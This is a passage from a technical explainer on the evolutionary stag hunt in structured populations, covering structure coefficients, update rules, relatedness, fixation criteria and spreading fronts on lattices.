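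In this respect the cubic lattice behaves like a random graph with about four neighbours per player instead of six. Both uniform states of the altered game are stable for h between roughly 0.25 and 0.75, a narrower range than the 0.17 to 0.83 in the table. Pair approximation therefore gives the correct form of the equation for this lattice but understates the graph's effect. Even a corrected value of x* is not enough to predict the outcome on a lattice, because the mix can differ between regions and moving fronts between them can decide the outcome.

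The method also works only for k > 2. On a ring, where k = 2, the formula for q(s|s) gives 1 for any x, which would mean that stag hunters have only stag-hunting neighbours, and the expressions for m divide by zero. Ohtsuki and Nowak analyse the ring separately.

Selection must be weak, but the population must be large enough for the effects of selection to show despite the randomness. The 2008 paper requires Nw to be much greater than 1, where N is the number of players. Nw was 100 in the simulations. With only 100 players and the same w of 0.01, Nw would be 1, and chance could easily carry the population across a tipping point. If w is large, payoffs change the overall mix while the neighbourhoods are still forming, and the separation into a fast and a slow process breaks down.

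Ohtsuki and Nowak expected their equation to remain a good approximation for many games under stronger selection and on many irregular graphs, where the average degree replaces k. *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (2020) notes that the conjecture about irregular graphs rests on computer simulations. Those simulations were of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one strategy wins from every start, so they did not test how well the equation locates a tipping point.

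## The condition that replaces risk dominance on a graph

In a well-mixed population, stag has the larger basin of attraction if R + S > T + P, which is also the definition of risk dominance. On a graph, the corresponding condition is

σR + S > T + σP.

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under weak selection a condition of this form holds for a wide range of population structures and update rules. The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs, so one calculation of σ covers every stag hunt with those four fixed.

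### Where the single number comes from

The theorem concerns a finite population with mutation, in which a player who would normally copy a strategy sometimes takes one at random instead. Neither strategy can therefore disappear for good. Tarnita and colleagues define selection as favouring stag if more than half of the population hunts stag on average over the long run.

If payoffs had no effect on reproduction, the average would be exactly one half, because the two strategies would differ only in name. A weak game shifts the average slightly. Fitness is linear in the payoffs, and to a first approximation so is the shift, which therefore has the form

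aR + bS − cT − dP,

where the weights depend on the network and the update rule. Exchanging the names of the two strategies swaps R with P and S with T, and it must reverse the shift. This is only possible if a = d and b = c, which leaves a(R − P) + b(S − T). Dividing by b gives the condition above, with σ = a/b. (The theorem also assumes that a strategy does not become rarer by earning more against the other one, so that b is not negative.)

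The argument requires an update rule that responds smoothly to small payoff differences, such as birth-death, death-birth or pairwise comparison. It doesn't apply to best response or unconditional imitation, because under those rules even a tiny payoff difference fully determines the choice.

Results about the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore be reused for the stag hunt. Suppose each cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains b, which makes R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. If σ is above 1, the condition becomes b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). Biologists already knew that death-birth updating on a large regular graph favours cooperation when b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours. Setting (σ + 1)/(σ − 1) equal to k gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

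### Risk dominance plus weighted efficiency

The condition can be rewritten as

(R + S − T − P) + (σ − 1)(R − P) > 0.

The first bracket is positive if stag is risk-dominant, and R − P is positive if all-stag is the efficient equilibrium. If σ = 1, only risk dominance matters. If σ > 1, efficiency also matters and can outweigh a risk disadvantage. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, identify σ > 1 as the property that allows selection to favor an efficient equilibrium over a risk-dominant one.

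In the simple version of the game (R = 1, S = 0, T = P = h), selection favours stag if h < σ/(1 + σ). For large regular graphs, this gives the following upper limits on the value of a hare:

| Update rule | σ | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Death-birth | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
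| Proportional imitation | (k + 3)/(k + 1) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

For k = 3 and above, the tipping point of the graph equation also crosses one half at these values of h. With h = 0.6, stag has a risk disadvantage of 0.2. Under death-birth updating with three neighbours, σ is 2 and the efficiency term adds 0.4, which outweighs the disadvantage. With five neighbours, σ is 1.5 and the efficiency term adds 0.2, which exactly cancels it.

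The column for k = 2 describes a ring, where the graph equation breaks down but σ is easy to find. Consider a block of stag hunters next to a block of hare hunters, under death-birth updating:

- If the hare hunter at the boundary dies, a stag hunter who earns R + S competes for the place with a hare hunter who earns 2P.
- If the stag hunter at the boundary dies, a hare hunter who earns T + P competes with a stag hunter who earns 2R.

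The boundary tends to move into hare territory if R + S − 2P > T + P − 2R, which simplifies to 3R + S > T + 3P. So σ = 3, and stag can be favoured even if a hare is worth almost three quarters of a share in the stag. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* also relates σ to a moving boundary in this way, for games with more than two players.

In small populations σ is lower. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) gives exact values for graphs on which every position looks the same. For N players with k neighbours each, σ is (N − 2)/N under birth-death updating and (k + 1 − 4k/N)/(k − 1) under death-birth updating. With four neighbours, h = 0.6 and death-birth updating, selection favours stag only if there are more than 32 players.

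### Why the update rules differ

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, attribute much of the difference between update rules to whether players who compete with each other also play each other. To isolate this effect, they study a well-mixed population, where no clusters can form.

Suppose a stag hunter and a hare hunter compare payoffs after each has played k games. If they drew all their partners at random, the tipping point would be h, whatever the value of k. Now suppose instead that they play each other and draw only the remaining k − 1 partners at random. The stag hunter gets nothing from the game with its competitor, so it earns (k − 1)x on average, where x is the share of stag hunters. The hare hunter earns kh. The two payoffs are equal at

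x = kh/(k − 1),

which is higher than h by h/(k − 1). With h = 0.6, the tipping point is 0.9 for three games, 0.8 for four and 0.67 for ten. When k(1 − h) ≤ 1, it reaches or exceeds 1, so stag has no basin of attraction and hare wins from every mixed start. For h = 0.6 this already happens with two games each.

The same limit, h = 1 − 1/k, appeared in the birth-death equation on a graph, so playing against one's competitors is enough to eliminate stag's basin even without clustering. Below the limit, clustering helps stag slightly by lowering the tipping point. For k = 3 and h = 0.6, the tipping point under birth-death is 0.9 in the well-mixed version and 0.8 on the graph.

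Under death-birth updating, the neighbours of a player who has died compete to fill the vacant site. On a large random regular graph, these competitors are hardly ever neighbours of each other. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, they share some partners but don't play each other. With eight neighbours, some of them do play each other. Stag hunters therefore keep the benefit of clustering and mostly avoid the disadvantage of playing their competitors.

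The formulas for neighbourhoods from the graph equation show why birth-death leads back to risk dominance. When a link joins a stag hunter and a hare hunter, the stag hunter has (k − 2)x + 1 stag-hunting neighbours on average, as in the calculation of the tipping point. The hare hunter has the same number, counting the stag hunter on that link. The two competitors therefore face the same average mix of neighbours, just as a single player does when comparing two possible replies. When half of the population hunts stag, so do half of these neighbours on average, which matches the even odds in the definition of risk dominance.

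Allen and Nowak object that the overlap between competitors and partners "appears incomplete" as an explanation. In their model, players play the game on one network and spread their strategies on another, so a player's partners need not be its competitors. σ is still 1 under birth-death updating in a large population.

Their own explanation compares the payoff of a typical stag hunter with the payoffs of players some number of steps away. The relevant distance is one step under birth-death and two steps under death-birth, and proportional imitation uses a weighted average of the two. A player one step from a stag hunter has at least that stag hunter as a neighbour, so on average players at this distance have slightly more stag-hunting neighbours than the stag hunter itself has. Players two steps away have fewer on average than the stag hunter does.

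Separate networks for playing and copying also show when keeping partners and competitors apart stops helping. Suppose each player has three game partners and three neighbours whose strategies it can copy. For death-birth updating, Tarnita and colleagues' formula gives a σ of 2 if these are the same three people, 1.25 if only one person is in both groups, and 1 if the groups don't overlap. Stag hunters gain from playing people who are likely to share their strategy because one copied the other, directly or through a chain of neighbours. If partners and neighbours are unrelated, avoiding competitors brings no benefit.

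### Same best replies, different winners

Two games with the same R − T and the same P − S have the same best replies, but if σ is not 1, selection can favour different strategies in them. Here are two games on a large graph with three neighbours per player and death-birth updating, so that σ = 2:

| | R | S | T | P | R − T | P − S | σR + S | T + σP | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
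| Simple stag hunt | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Stag |
| Bonus of 1 for meeting a hare hunter | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | Hare |

In a well-mixed population, both games have a tipping point of 0.6. On the graph, the bonus raises the tipping point from 0.35 to 1.1 because hare hunters have more hare-hunting neighbours than stag hunters do and so collect the bonus more often. Stag therefore no longer has a basin of attraction.

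The bonus turns the stag hunt into a coordination game in which all-hare is efficient. But the winner can change even when the efficient equilibrium stays the same. For example, adding 0.5 to both payoffs against a stag hunter turns the stag hunt (R, S, T, P) = (1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) into another stag hunt, (1.5, 0.2, 1.3, 0.8). All-stag is efficient in both games, and the well-mixed tipping point is 0.75 in both. On the same graph, selection favours hare in the original game (2.2 against 2.4) and stag in the modified one (3.2 against 2.9).

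Hauert and Miękisz find a similar failure without a network. If competitors always play each other, the shifted tipping point depends on T − S, so adding a constant to both payoffs against the same partner moves it. On a graph with birth-death updating, this effect cancels the effect of clustering, so games with the same best replies remain equivalent.

### Relatedness

Biologists often describe the tendency of like to meet like as relatedness. Van Cleve and Lehmann (2013), in *Stochastic stability and the evolution of coordination in spatially structured populations*, use this idea to analyse the stag hunt. Each player inherits a probability z of hunting stag, rather than a fixed strategy, and z evolves through small mutations.

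In the simple version of the game, a mutant who hunts stag slightly more often changes its own payoff in proportion to z − h. A partner who does the same changes the mutant's payoff in proportion to z. If the mutant's partners are likely to carry the same mutation, both effects matter. Van Cleve and Lehmann multiply the partner's effect by κ, called scaled relatedness, which lies between −1 and 1. It rises with the genetic similarity of partners and falls with the competition between them for places. Selection increases z if

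z − h + κz > 0, or z > h/(1 + κ).

Positive relatedness lowers the threshold for stag. Under death-birth updating on a large regular graph where each player has k neighbours, κ is 1/k, so with three neighbours and h = 0.6 the threshold is 0.45. This threshold applies to a population whose members all hunt stag with the same probability. The graph equation gave 0.35 because it describes a mixture of players who always hunt stag and players who never do. Since σ = (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), both thresholds fall below one half under the same condition.

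κ is negative if those who benefit from a player's behaviour are mainly its competitors. For example, if groups of four reduce their offspring to a fixed number before anyone migrates, group members compete mostly with each other and κ is −1/3. This gives the same threshold as Hauert and Miękisz's model with k = 3, where each player also has its competitor as one of three partners. In general, setting κ = −1/k gives their shifted tipping point.

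Negative relatedness can make hare win even when stag is both efficient and risk-dominant. With h = 0.4, stag meets both criteria, and its threshold in a large well-mixed population is 0.4. With κ = −1/3, the threshold rises to 0.6 and hare has the larger basin. The structure coefficient σ is then 1/2, and because it is below 1, the efficiency term counts against stag.

Van Cleve and Lehmann can still use a single κ for hunts with more than two players because they consider only small mutations. Fixed strategies require more than one coefficient, and *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* uses three for a ring on which each player plays a joint game with both neighbours. In some of Van Cleve and Lehmann's many-player coordination games, strongly negative relatedness makes a mixture of the two actions stable, which never happens in a two-player stag hunt between randomly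 matched partners.

### What "favoured" means

Researchers use "favoured" for several advantages. One is a larger basin of attraction in an infinite population. Another is a higher fixation probability, which is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over a finite population. A third is greater long-run abundance when mutation keeps reintroducing both strategies.

Allen and Nowak prove that, under weak selection, the last two agree when mutations are rare. The population is then almost always all-stag or all-hare, and occasionally switches between them. It spends more time in all-stag if a lone stag hunter is more likely to take over an all-hare population than a lone hare hunter is to take over an all-stag one. On large regular graphs, this is also the condition for stag to have the larger basin.

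More mutation breaks up clusters and usually reduces σ. Tarnita and colleagues simulated a ring of five players under death-birth updating and found that σ was 1.27 at a mutation rate of 20%, compared with 1.4 when mutations are very rare.

A demanding alternative is to compare a newcomer with pure chance. If payoffs had no effect, a strategy that started with one of the N players would take over with probability 1/N. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a fixation probability above 1/N the absolute measure of success. The relative measure compares the two strategies with each other.

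On a large regular graph, a newcomer beats 1/N under weak selection if its strategy needs less than one third of the population to start spreading. The threshold is a third and not a half because most newcomers' strategies die out while still rare, so what happens at low shares has more influence on the result. With three neighbours and h = 0.6, the criteria compare as follows:

| | Birth-death | Death-birth |
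|---|---|---|
| Share of stag hunters needed for stag to spread | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Larger basin of attraction | Hare | Stag |
| Higher fixation probability | Hare | Stag |
| More common in the long run, with rare mutation | Hare | Stag |
| Does a lone stag hunter beat 1/N? | No | No |
| Does a lone hare hunter beat 1/N? | Yes | No |

Under death-birth updating, selection favours stag in every comparison between the two strategies. Yet a lone stag hunter is slightly less likely to take over the population than it would be without selection, and a lone hare hunter is even less likely to do so.

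The size of the advantage also varies. In Tarnita and colleagues' theorem, a long-run average of 50.1% stag hunters is enough for selection to favour stag, and the average will be close to one half if selection is very weak relative to the population size. Van Cleve and Lehmann instead let the population grow without limit, so that it spends nearly all its time near one of the two uniform states. In Durrett's results for infinite lattices with three or more dimensions, the comparison with one half matters even more, because it determines which strategy spreads from almost any starting mix.

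σ also doesn't show whether the starting mix affects the outcome. Under death-birth updating with three neighbours, selection favours stag at both h = 0.4 and h = 0.6, but in the graph equation the starting mix affects the outcome only at h = 0.6.

### Degree and stability in finite populations

A strategy can have the smaller basin and still be hard to displace once everyone uses it. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, studied this kind of stability for birth-death updating on random regular networks. They count a uniform population as stable only if its members earn more on average than the newcomers and the newcomers' probability of taking over is below the neutral value, which is 1/N for a single newcomer.

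In a large all-stag population, a few hare hunters earn h per game while almost everyone else earns close to 1, so stag always passes the payoff test. The replacement test is harder. For the simple stag hunt in a large population, Dubey and Chakraborty's condition reduces to

h < (2k − 1)/(3k).

With h = 0.6, all-stag therefore passes only if each player has more than five neighbours. With three, four and five neighbours, the tipping points under birth-death are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.67, so hare hunters need at most a third of the population to start spreading. With six neighbours the tipping point is 0.65, and a lone hare hunter is less likely to take over than chance alone would predict. All-hare passes both tests whenever each player has three or more neighbours.

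Whether all-stag counts as stable can depend on the definition of stability. In the graph equation, all-stag with three neighbours resists any small group of hare hunters at h = 0.6, because the tipping point is below 1. In a finite population, chance sometimes takes the hare hunters from a single player to 20%, and selection then favours them. This happens often enough that a lone hare hunter is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer.

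Dubey and Chakraborty's main contribution is to extend the analysis to two kinds of newcomer at once. They examined networks of 11 to 200 players with ten newcomers, split one to nine or nine to one between the two kinds. In their three-strategy coordination game, only the strategy with the highest payoff against itself was stable when players had few neighbours. They suggest that a cluster of newcomers could overturn an established convention on such a network. In the stag hunt with h = 0.6, however, only the less efficient strategy is stable at low degree under birth-death updating. They derived their formulas using weak selection and pair approximation.

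### Irregular networks and strong selection

Tarnita and colleagues' theorem does not require every player to have the same number of neighbours, but σ may be hard to calculate on an irregular network. According to Nowak and colleagues, simulations suggest that (k + 1)/(k − 1) still works in some cases if k is the average degree and degrees do not vary too much.

Using the average degree in the formula can give a badly wrong result on a star, where one central player is linked to everyone else. A large star has an average degree of about 2, like a ring, so the formula would give σ = 3, but the exact value under death-birth updating is 1. At h = 0.6, selection therefore favours stag on the ring and hare on the star.

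Zhang and colleagues give a condition for death-birth updating that covers any payoffs R, S, T and P on any network. To find how likely two players are to share a strategy, one can trace back whom each copied, whom that player had copied, and so on. The two trails behave like random walks on the network, and if they meet, the players got their strategy from the same source. The condition contains the average times such walks take to meet, which a computer can calculate for a given network.

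Their condition determines when a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population exceeds 1/N, and it involves three walks at once. Comparing the two strategies with each other is easier, because one can calculate the critical benefit-to-cost ratio of the Prisoner's Dilemma and convert it to σ. A negative ratio gives a σ below 1. Zhang and colleagues find that the ratio is negative on a wheel (a ring whose players are all linked to a central player) with up to eight players and positive on larger wheels. Efficiency therefore counts against stag on small wheels and in its favour on larger ones.

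Strong selection is a more serious limitation, because the derivation of σ keeps only the first-order effect of payoffs. Some update rules are unaffected in a well-mixed population. Tarnita and colleagues note that under pairwise comparison, σ = (N − 2)/N holds at any strength of selection. But if players reproduce in proportion to fitness, the same payoff advantage matters more when everyone else earns little.

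Van Cleve and Lehmann's model shows what can follow from this, since it assumes small mutations but not small payoffs. One of their examples has R = 2, S = 0.15, T = 1.1 and P = 1, in a well-mixed population with a baseline fitness of 1. Stag is efficient and barely risk-dominant, with a tipping point of 0.486. When almost everyone hunts hare, a stag hunter earns 0.85 less than a hare hunter and average fitness is 2, so the relative disadvantage is 0.43. When almost everyone hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 0.9 more and average fitness is 3, so the relative advantage is only 0.30. The disadvantage outweighs the advantage, and in the long run a large population hunts hare. In their formula, a scaled relatedness of only about 0.04 would be enough to reverse the result.

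Evidence about strong selection on networks comes largely from simulations. Hauert and Miękisz, summarising earlier work, report that spatial structure generally favours the risk-dominant strategy in the stag hunt, although noise can change the outcome qualitatively.

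## Spreading clusters on lattices: why the starting mix stops mattering

On a sparse graph, the tipping point can disappear because one uniform state becomes unstable and even rare newcomers tend to multiply. A lattice can also make the starting mix irrelevant when both uniform states resist a lone deviant, if a large enough cluster of one strategy grows at the expense of the other. If every player on an infinite lattice starts with stag or hare at random, such a cluster exists somewhere, however rare its strategy is, and eventually reaches every player.

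If 5% of a well-mixed population hunts stag, every player faces 5% stag hunters, and at h = 0.45 stag hunting dies out. But on an infinite lattice with the same 5%, some regions consist entirely of stag hunters by chance. The outcome depends on whether such a region expands or shrinks at its edge.

### Best response on an infinite grid

The cleanest result of this kind concerns players who choose a best response. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2013), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, put a player on every point of an infinite square lattice in d dimensions, so that each has 2d neighbours. Each player starts as a stag hunter with probability p, independently of the others, and reconsiders at random times. If both strategies would pay the same, it keeps the one it has. If n of the 2d neighbours hunt stag, stag pays more when

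(R − T)n > (P − S)(2d − n).

Evilsizor and Lanchier call a strategy "selfish" if it gives more to a partner who uses the same strategy than to one who uses the other. Stag is selfish if R > T and hare is selfish if P > S, so a selfish strategy is one whose uniform state is a strict Nash equilibrium. Both strategies are selfish in a stag hunt. The "most selfish" strategy is stag if R − T > P − S and hare if the inequality is reversed, so it is the risk-dominant strategy.

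Their theorem covers any number of dimensions. If R − T > P − S > 0 and p is positive, the probability that any given player hunts stag tends to 1. If the first inequality is reversed, the probability of hunting hare tends to 1, provided that a positive share of players hunts hare at the start. The efficiency gain from hunting stag, R − P, does not affect the result because players' best responses do not depend on it.

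In the simple version of the game, stag pays more when n > 2dh. Under the same update rule, a well-mixed population has its tipping point at h. On the lattice, stag takes over from a starting share of 1% when h = 0.45, and hare does the same when h = 0.55.

The size of the advantage hardly matters, because n is a whole number on the square grid. For every h between 1/4 and 1/2, a player hunts stag if at least two of its four neighbours do, so games with h = 0.26 and h = 0.49 behave identically. For h between 1/2 and 3/4, two hare-hunting neighbours are enough to make hare the best response.

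If h is below 1/(2d), one stag-hunting neighbour is enough to make a player hunt stag. Two adjacent stag hunters therefore keep each other hunting stag, and every player next to the cluster joins it at their next revision. On a line, 1/(2d) is 1/2, so this argument proves the whole theorem. It also explains how a few mistakes can switch an entire ring to stag. In higher dimensions, the theorem is harder to prove for h between 1/(2d) and 1/2.

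### Blocks that only grow

On the square grid with h between 1/4 and 1/2, a lone stag hunter has no stag-hunting neighbours and goes back to hare. The hare hunters around him see only one stag hunter and keep hunting hare. In a 2 × 2 block of stag hunters, each member has two stag-hunting neighbours and keeps hunting stag. But the players just outside the block still see only one stag hunter each, so the block can't grow unless there are other stag hunters nearby.

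The proof begins with monotonicity, which means that an extra stag hunter never makes stag less attractive to anyone. Suppose the players in two copies of the lattice revise at the same moments, and the second copy starts with all the stag hunters of the first and some more. At every later time, anyone who hunts stag in the first copy also does so in the second. It is therefore enough to prove that stag takes over from the sparser start. Evilsizor and Lanchier use this to simplify the starting state. They divide the lattice into blocks of 2 × 2 players (2^d players in d dimensions) and turn every stag hunter outside an all-stag block into a hare hunter.

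After this thinning, each remaining stag hunter has at least d stag-hunting neighbours out of 2d. Since stag is risk-dominant, it is the better reply when at least half of a player's neighbours hunt stag, so none of these players switches to hare. Any player who joins them only adds to their stag-hunting neighbours, so the set of stag hunters can only grow. On an infinite lattice, infinitely many players revise in any interval, so there is no first revision from which to start an induction. The proof therefore uses intervals so short that the players who revise form separate finite groups, which do not affect each other during that time.

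Suppose a block of hare hunters has a full stag block on its left and another below it. The player in the corner between the two has two stag-hunting neighbours and will switch. The two players next to it in the block then also have two stag-hunting neighbours each, so they switch, and the last player follows. The blocks therefore behave like sites in bootstrap percolation, a process in which an empty site fills once enough of its neighbours are full and never empties again. Roberto Schonmann proved in 1992 that if the required number of neighbours is at most d, bootstrap percolation fills the whole infinite d-dimensional lattice from any positive starting density. On the square grid, a block starts full with probability q = p⁴, which is small but positive.

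The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that a block fills when any d of its neighbours are full, but on the square grid full blocks on the left and right are not enough, because each player between them would see only one stag hunter. The proof needs a stricter version of bootstrap percolation, in which a block fills only if it has a full neighbour along each axis. That version also fills the infinite lattice, so the theorem still holds.

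To see why on the square grid, take a full square with m blocks on each side and the strip of m blocks just outside one edge. If the strip contains a full block, the block next to it has two full neighbours, one in the strip and one in the square, so it fills, and the rest of the strip then fills the same way. The strip contains no full block with probability (1 − q)^m, so a small square usually stops growing. Once m is well above 1/q, failure is very unlikely, and each success makes the next failure less likely still. The failure probabilities over all sizes add up to a finite number, so a square has a positive chance of growing forever. An infinite lattice has infinitely many places where this could happen, so it happens somewhere.

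### Why a 300 × 300 grid can freeze

Evilsizor and Lanchier also show two simulations on a grid of 300 × 300 players. In one, stag was heading for a complete takeover by time 25. The other ended with separate rectangles of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters, which they observe when stag is only slightly risk-dominant and few players hunt stag at the start. Nobody in such a state gains by switching, because a stag hunter at the corner of a rectangle has two stag-hunting neighbours and a hare hunter beside a straight edge has only one. Evilsizor and Lanchier call these pictures misleading because the theorem rules out this outcome on the infinite lattice, and they attribute it to the grid's finite size.

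The size of the grid matters a lot when few players hunt stag at the start. If 10% do, q is 1/10,000, and only about two of the 22,500 blocks in the 300 × 300 grid start full. A strip across the whole grid is 150 blocks long and has only a 1.5% chance of containing a full one. A square would need to be around 10,000 blocks wide, or 20,000 players, before it could be expected to have full blocks along its edges to help it grow. If half of the players hunt stag at the start, q is 1/16 and a strip of 150 blocks almost certainly contains a full one.

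In this block picture, a given block starts an unstoppable square with probability roughly e^(−3.3/q) for small q. At a 10% start, that is a decimal point followed by more than 14,000 zeros. An unstoppable square is more likely in the real process, because stag hunters outside the full blocks also help. For example, two stag hunters who are diagonal neighbours, with only hare hunters around them, turn into a 2 × 2 block one time in six. But the theorem gives no estimate of how large a lattice must be or how long the takeover lasts. On a grid of any practical size, the starting share can still determine whether stag hunting takes over or the grid freezes in a mixture.

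The rectangles are a simple case of cohesive groups, whose members have enough neighbours inside the group to keep their strategy. If players instead copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, even an infinite lattice can freeze with both strategies present, as Foxall and Lanchier (2016) proved in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*.

### Moving fronts under weak selection

When selection is weak, players copy their neighbours almost at random, so a straight boundary between stag and hare does not stay in place. Durrett studied weak selection on infinite lattices of three or more dimensions, under birth-death and death-birth updating. He kept the selection strength w small but fixed, whereas in many results for finite populations w shrinks as the population grows.

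As on regular graphs, random copying settles the neighbourhoods long before the game changes the local share of stag hunters, u. The game needs a time of about 1/w to have much effect, and in that time copying carries a strategy over a distance of about 1/√w. Durrett shows that, on this scale, the local share follows a reaction-diffusion equation,

∂u/∂t = DΔu + φ(u).

The first term smooths out differences between neighbouring regions. Δu is positive where the share is below the average of its surroundings, and D is 1/(2d) if players interact only with their nearest neighbours. The second term is the replicator equation for a game with altered payoffs. For a stag hunt whose altered game is still bistable, it is the cubic

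φ(u) = K · u(1 − u)(u − ū),

where K is positive and ū is the tipping point of the altered game. The method needs at least three dimensions because on a line or a square grid, random copying alone eventually makes every finite region uniform. There is then no lasting local mixture from which to calculate the effect of the game.

If u is the same everywhere, the smoothing term vanishes and the tipping point works as it does in a well-mixed population. But suppose that everyone on the left hunts stag and everyone on the right hunts hare. The boundary blurs into a front, across which u falls gradually from 1 to 0. Stag gains ground in the part of the front where u is above ū, and hare gains ground where it is below. To see which gain is larger, one adds up φ over all values of u from 0 to 1. The sum is K(1 − 2ū)/12, which is positive exactly when ū is below one half. The front keeps its shape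 as it moves, and its speed is

c = √(DK/2) · (1 − 2ū),

where a positive c means that it advances into hare territory. Mathematicians call such a solution a travelling front or travelling wave.

By Durrett's theorem, stag takes over if ū < 1/2 and hare takes over if ū > 1/2. A strategy "takes over" if, for a box of any size, the probability that everyone in the box uses it from time t onwards tends to 1 as t grows. Durrett traces the observation that bistability disappears in space to his work with Simon Levin in the 1990s.

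The theorem requires interactions to be symmetric and have a finite range, with the same spread in every direction, and w to be below a limit that depends on the game. It doesn't cover exact ties. Durrett's example of a stag hunt, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1, is a tie under birth-death updating because R + S = T + P. Under death-birth updating, stag wins.

### The cubic lattice with six neighbours

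Under birth-death updating, ū is below one half exactly when stag is risk-dominant, so the risk-dominant strategy always wins. Death-birth updating can give a different winner. The local-competition term, called m in the graph equation, is here

θ = μ(R + S − T − P) + ν(T − S).

(In his list of examples, Durrett prints P instead of T in the last bracket, which makes no difference when the two are equal.) The numbers μ and ν depend on how often trails of copying, traced back as for irregular networks, meet on the lattice. Let A be the probability that the trails of two randomly chosen neighbours of a player never meet. Let B be the probability that three trails never meet, where the third starts one random step from the second. For six neighbours, Durrett's identities give

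1 + 2μ = (7/6) · A/B and ν = (1/6) · A/B.

In the simple version of the game, ū = h − μ(1 − 2h) − νh, so ū equals one half when (h − 1/2)(1 + 2μ) = νh. Both sides contain A/B, which cancels to leave 7(h − 1/2) = h, or h = 7/12. Stag therefore wins for h below 7/12, about 0.583, and hare wins above it. This threshold is exact, even though B is known only from simulations, and it agrees with the structure coefficient σ = 7/5 for six neighbours.

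At h = 0.55 hare is risk-dominant, but Durrett's figures for A and B give a ū of about 0.44, so stag takes over the infinite lattice. The altered game is bistable for h between roughly 0.31 and 0.85, so at h = 0.55 stag wins because its front advances, and all-hare would still resist a thin, even scattering of stag hunters. On the same lattice at the same h, hare wins under both birth-death and best-response updating.

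A cluster must be large to start the takeover. The front around a ball of stag hunters is curved, so each point on it has more hare hunters than stag hunters nearby, and the smoothing term pushes the front inwards. When the ball's radius r is large, the front moves outwards at about c − (d − 1)D/r, so the ball grows only if r exceeds (d − 1)D/c. At h = 0.55 and w = 0.01, this critical radius is roughly 160 players, and a ball of that size contains about 17 million players. Even a flat front takes almost 500 rounds of updating to advance by one player. As h approaches 7/12, the flat front's speed falls to zero and the critical radius grows without limit.

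Durrett compares his results with Christoph Hauert's simulations of death-birth updating on a square grid with four neighbours. Selection in those simulations was not weak, but the outcome in the bistable region also changed from one uniform state to the other within a very narrow range of payoffs.

### Spatial dominance

In 1999 the mathematician Josef Hofbauer used the direction of such fronts to choose between equilibria. He called an equilibrium spatially dominant if it spreads over the whole space once it prevails in a large enough finite region. This criterion assumes nothing about players' beliefs and doesn't require a starting share above the tipping point. For two strategies and unaltered payoffs, it selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the replicator equation with diffusion, for instance, stag spreads when x* is below one half, which is also the condition for stag to be risk-dominant.

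On the cubic lattice under death-birth updating, the local structure changes the payoffs before the front has any effect. All-stag can therefore be the spatially dominant equilibrium of the altered game even if hare is risk-dominant in the original. This change in payoffs is the only reason spatial dominance and risk dominance can differ.

How players move also matters. Novozhilov, Posvyanskii and Bratus (2011) point out in *On the reaction-diffusion replicator systems* that one can simply add diffusion to the replicator equation only if all strategies spread at the same rate. Otherwise the shares no longer add up to 1 everywhere, and the model must also specify how population density is regulated. Durrett's lattices meet this condition because their diffusion comes from random copying, which treats both strategies alike. If hare hunters roamed more widely than stag hunters, comparing ū with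 one half would no longer be enough.

### Payoffs as birth and death rates

Durrett's method requires payoffs to have only a small effect. Lanchier (2015) drops this assumption in *Evolutionary games on the lattice* and uses the payoff itself as a rate. A player with a positive payoff passes its strategy to a random neighbour at that rate. A player with a negative payoff copies a random neighbour's strategy at a rate equal to the size of that payoff. In a well-mixed population, this model gives the ordinary replicator equation.

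On a line where players interact with one neighbour on either side, Lanchier's theorem settles the simple stag hunt. From any positive starting shares, stag wins for h < 1/2 and hare wins for h > 1/2. This is because, at the boundary between two long blocks, the last stag hunter has one neighbour of each type and earns 1/2 on average, while the first hare hunter earns h. If T exceeds P, the proof does not cover every case. Hare still wins whenever it is risk-dominant, but the proof that stag wins needs R + S > 2T instead of R + S > T + P. A hare hunter between two stag hunters earns T from both, so the last hare hunters are harder to displace than a long block.

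In more dimensions the results are less complete. Lanchier proves, by comparison with a simpler model, that hare wins the simple game if h > 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of neighbours per player. For a square grid with eight neighbours, counting diagonals, this means h > 0.875. He also proves that stag wins if R is large enough while the other payoffs stay fixed. In the simple game this means that h is small enough, but he does not say how small. Between these ranges, he conjectures that the risk-dominant strategy always wins, even from a very low starting density. He bases the conjecture on what happens at the edge between two adjacent blocks, because he found the dividing line hard to locate by simulation.

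### Waiting for a critical cluster

On a finite lattice, a random start may contain no cluster large enough to grow, but chance can still create one later. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (So, Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) calculates how long this takes on a ring of patches. Each patch holds many players, who copy each other by pairwise comparison and sometimes switch strategies by mistake. Neighbouring patches also exchange players. Both nearly uniform states last a long time, but not forever.

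On a short ring, the exchange of players keeps the patches alike, so the whole population must cross the tipping point together. The expected wait for a switch in either direction grows exponentially with the number of players, as in a well-mixed population. On a longer ring, the population can also switch through what So and colleagues call a critical nucleus. In this uneven state, the risk-dominant strategy occupies one stretch of the ring, of exactly the size at which a small push will make it either grow or collapse.

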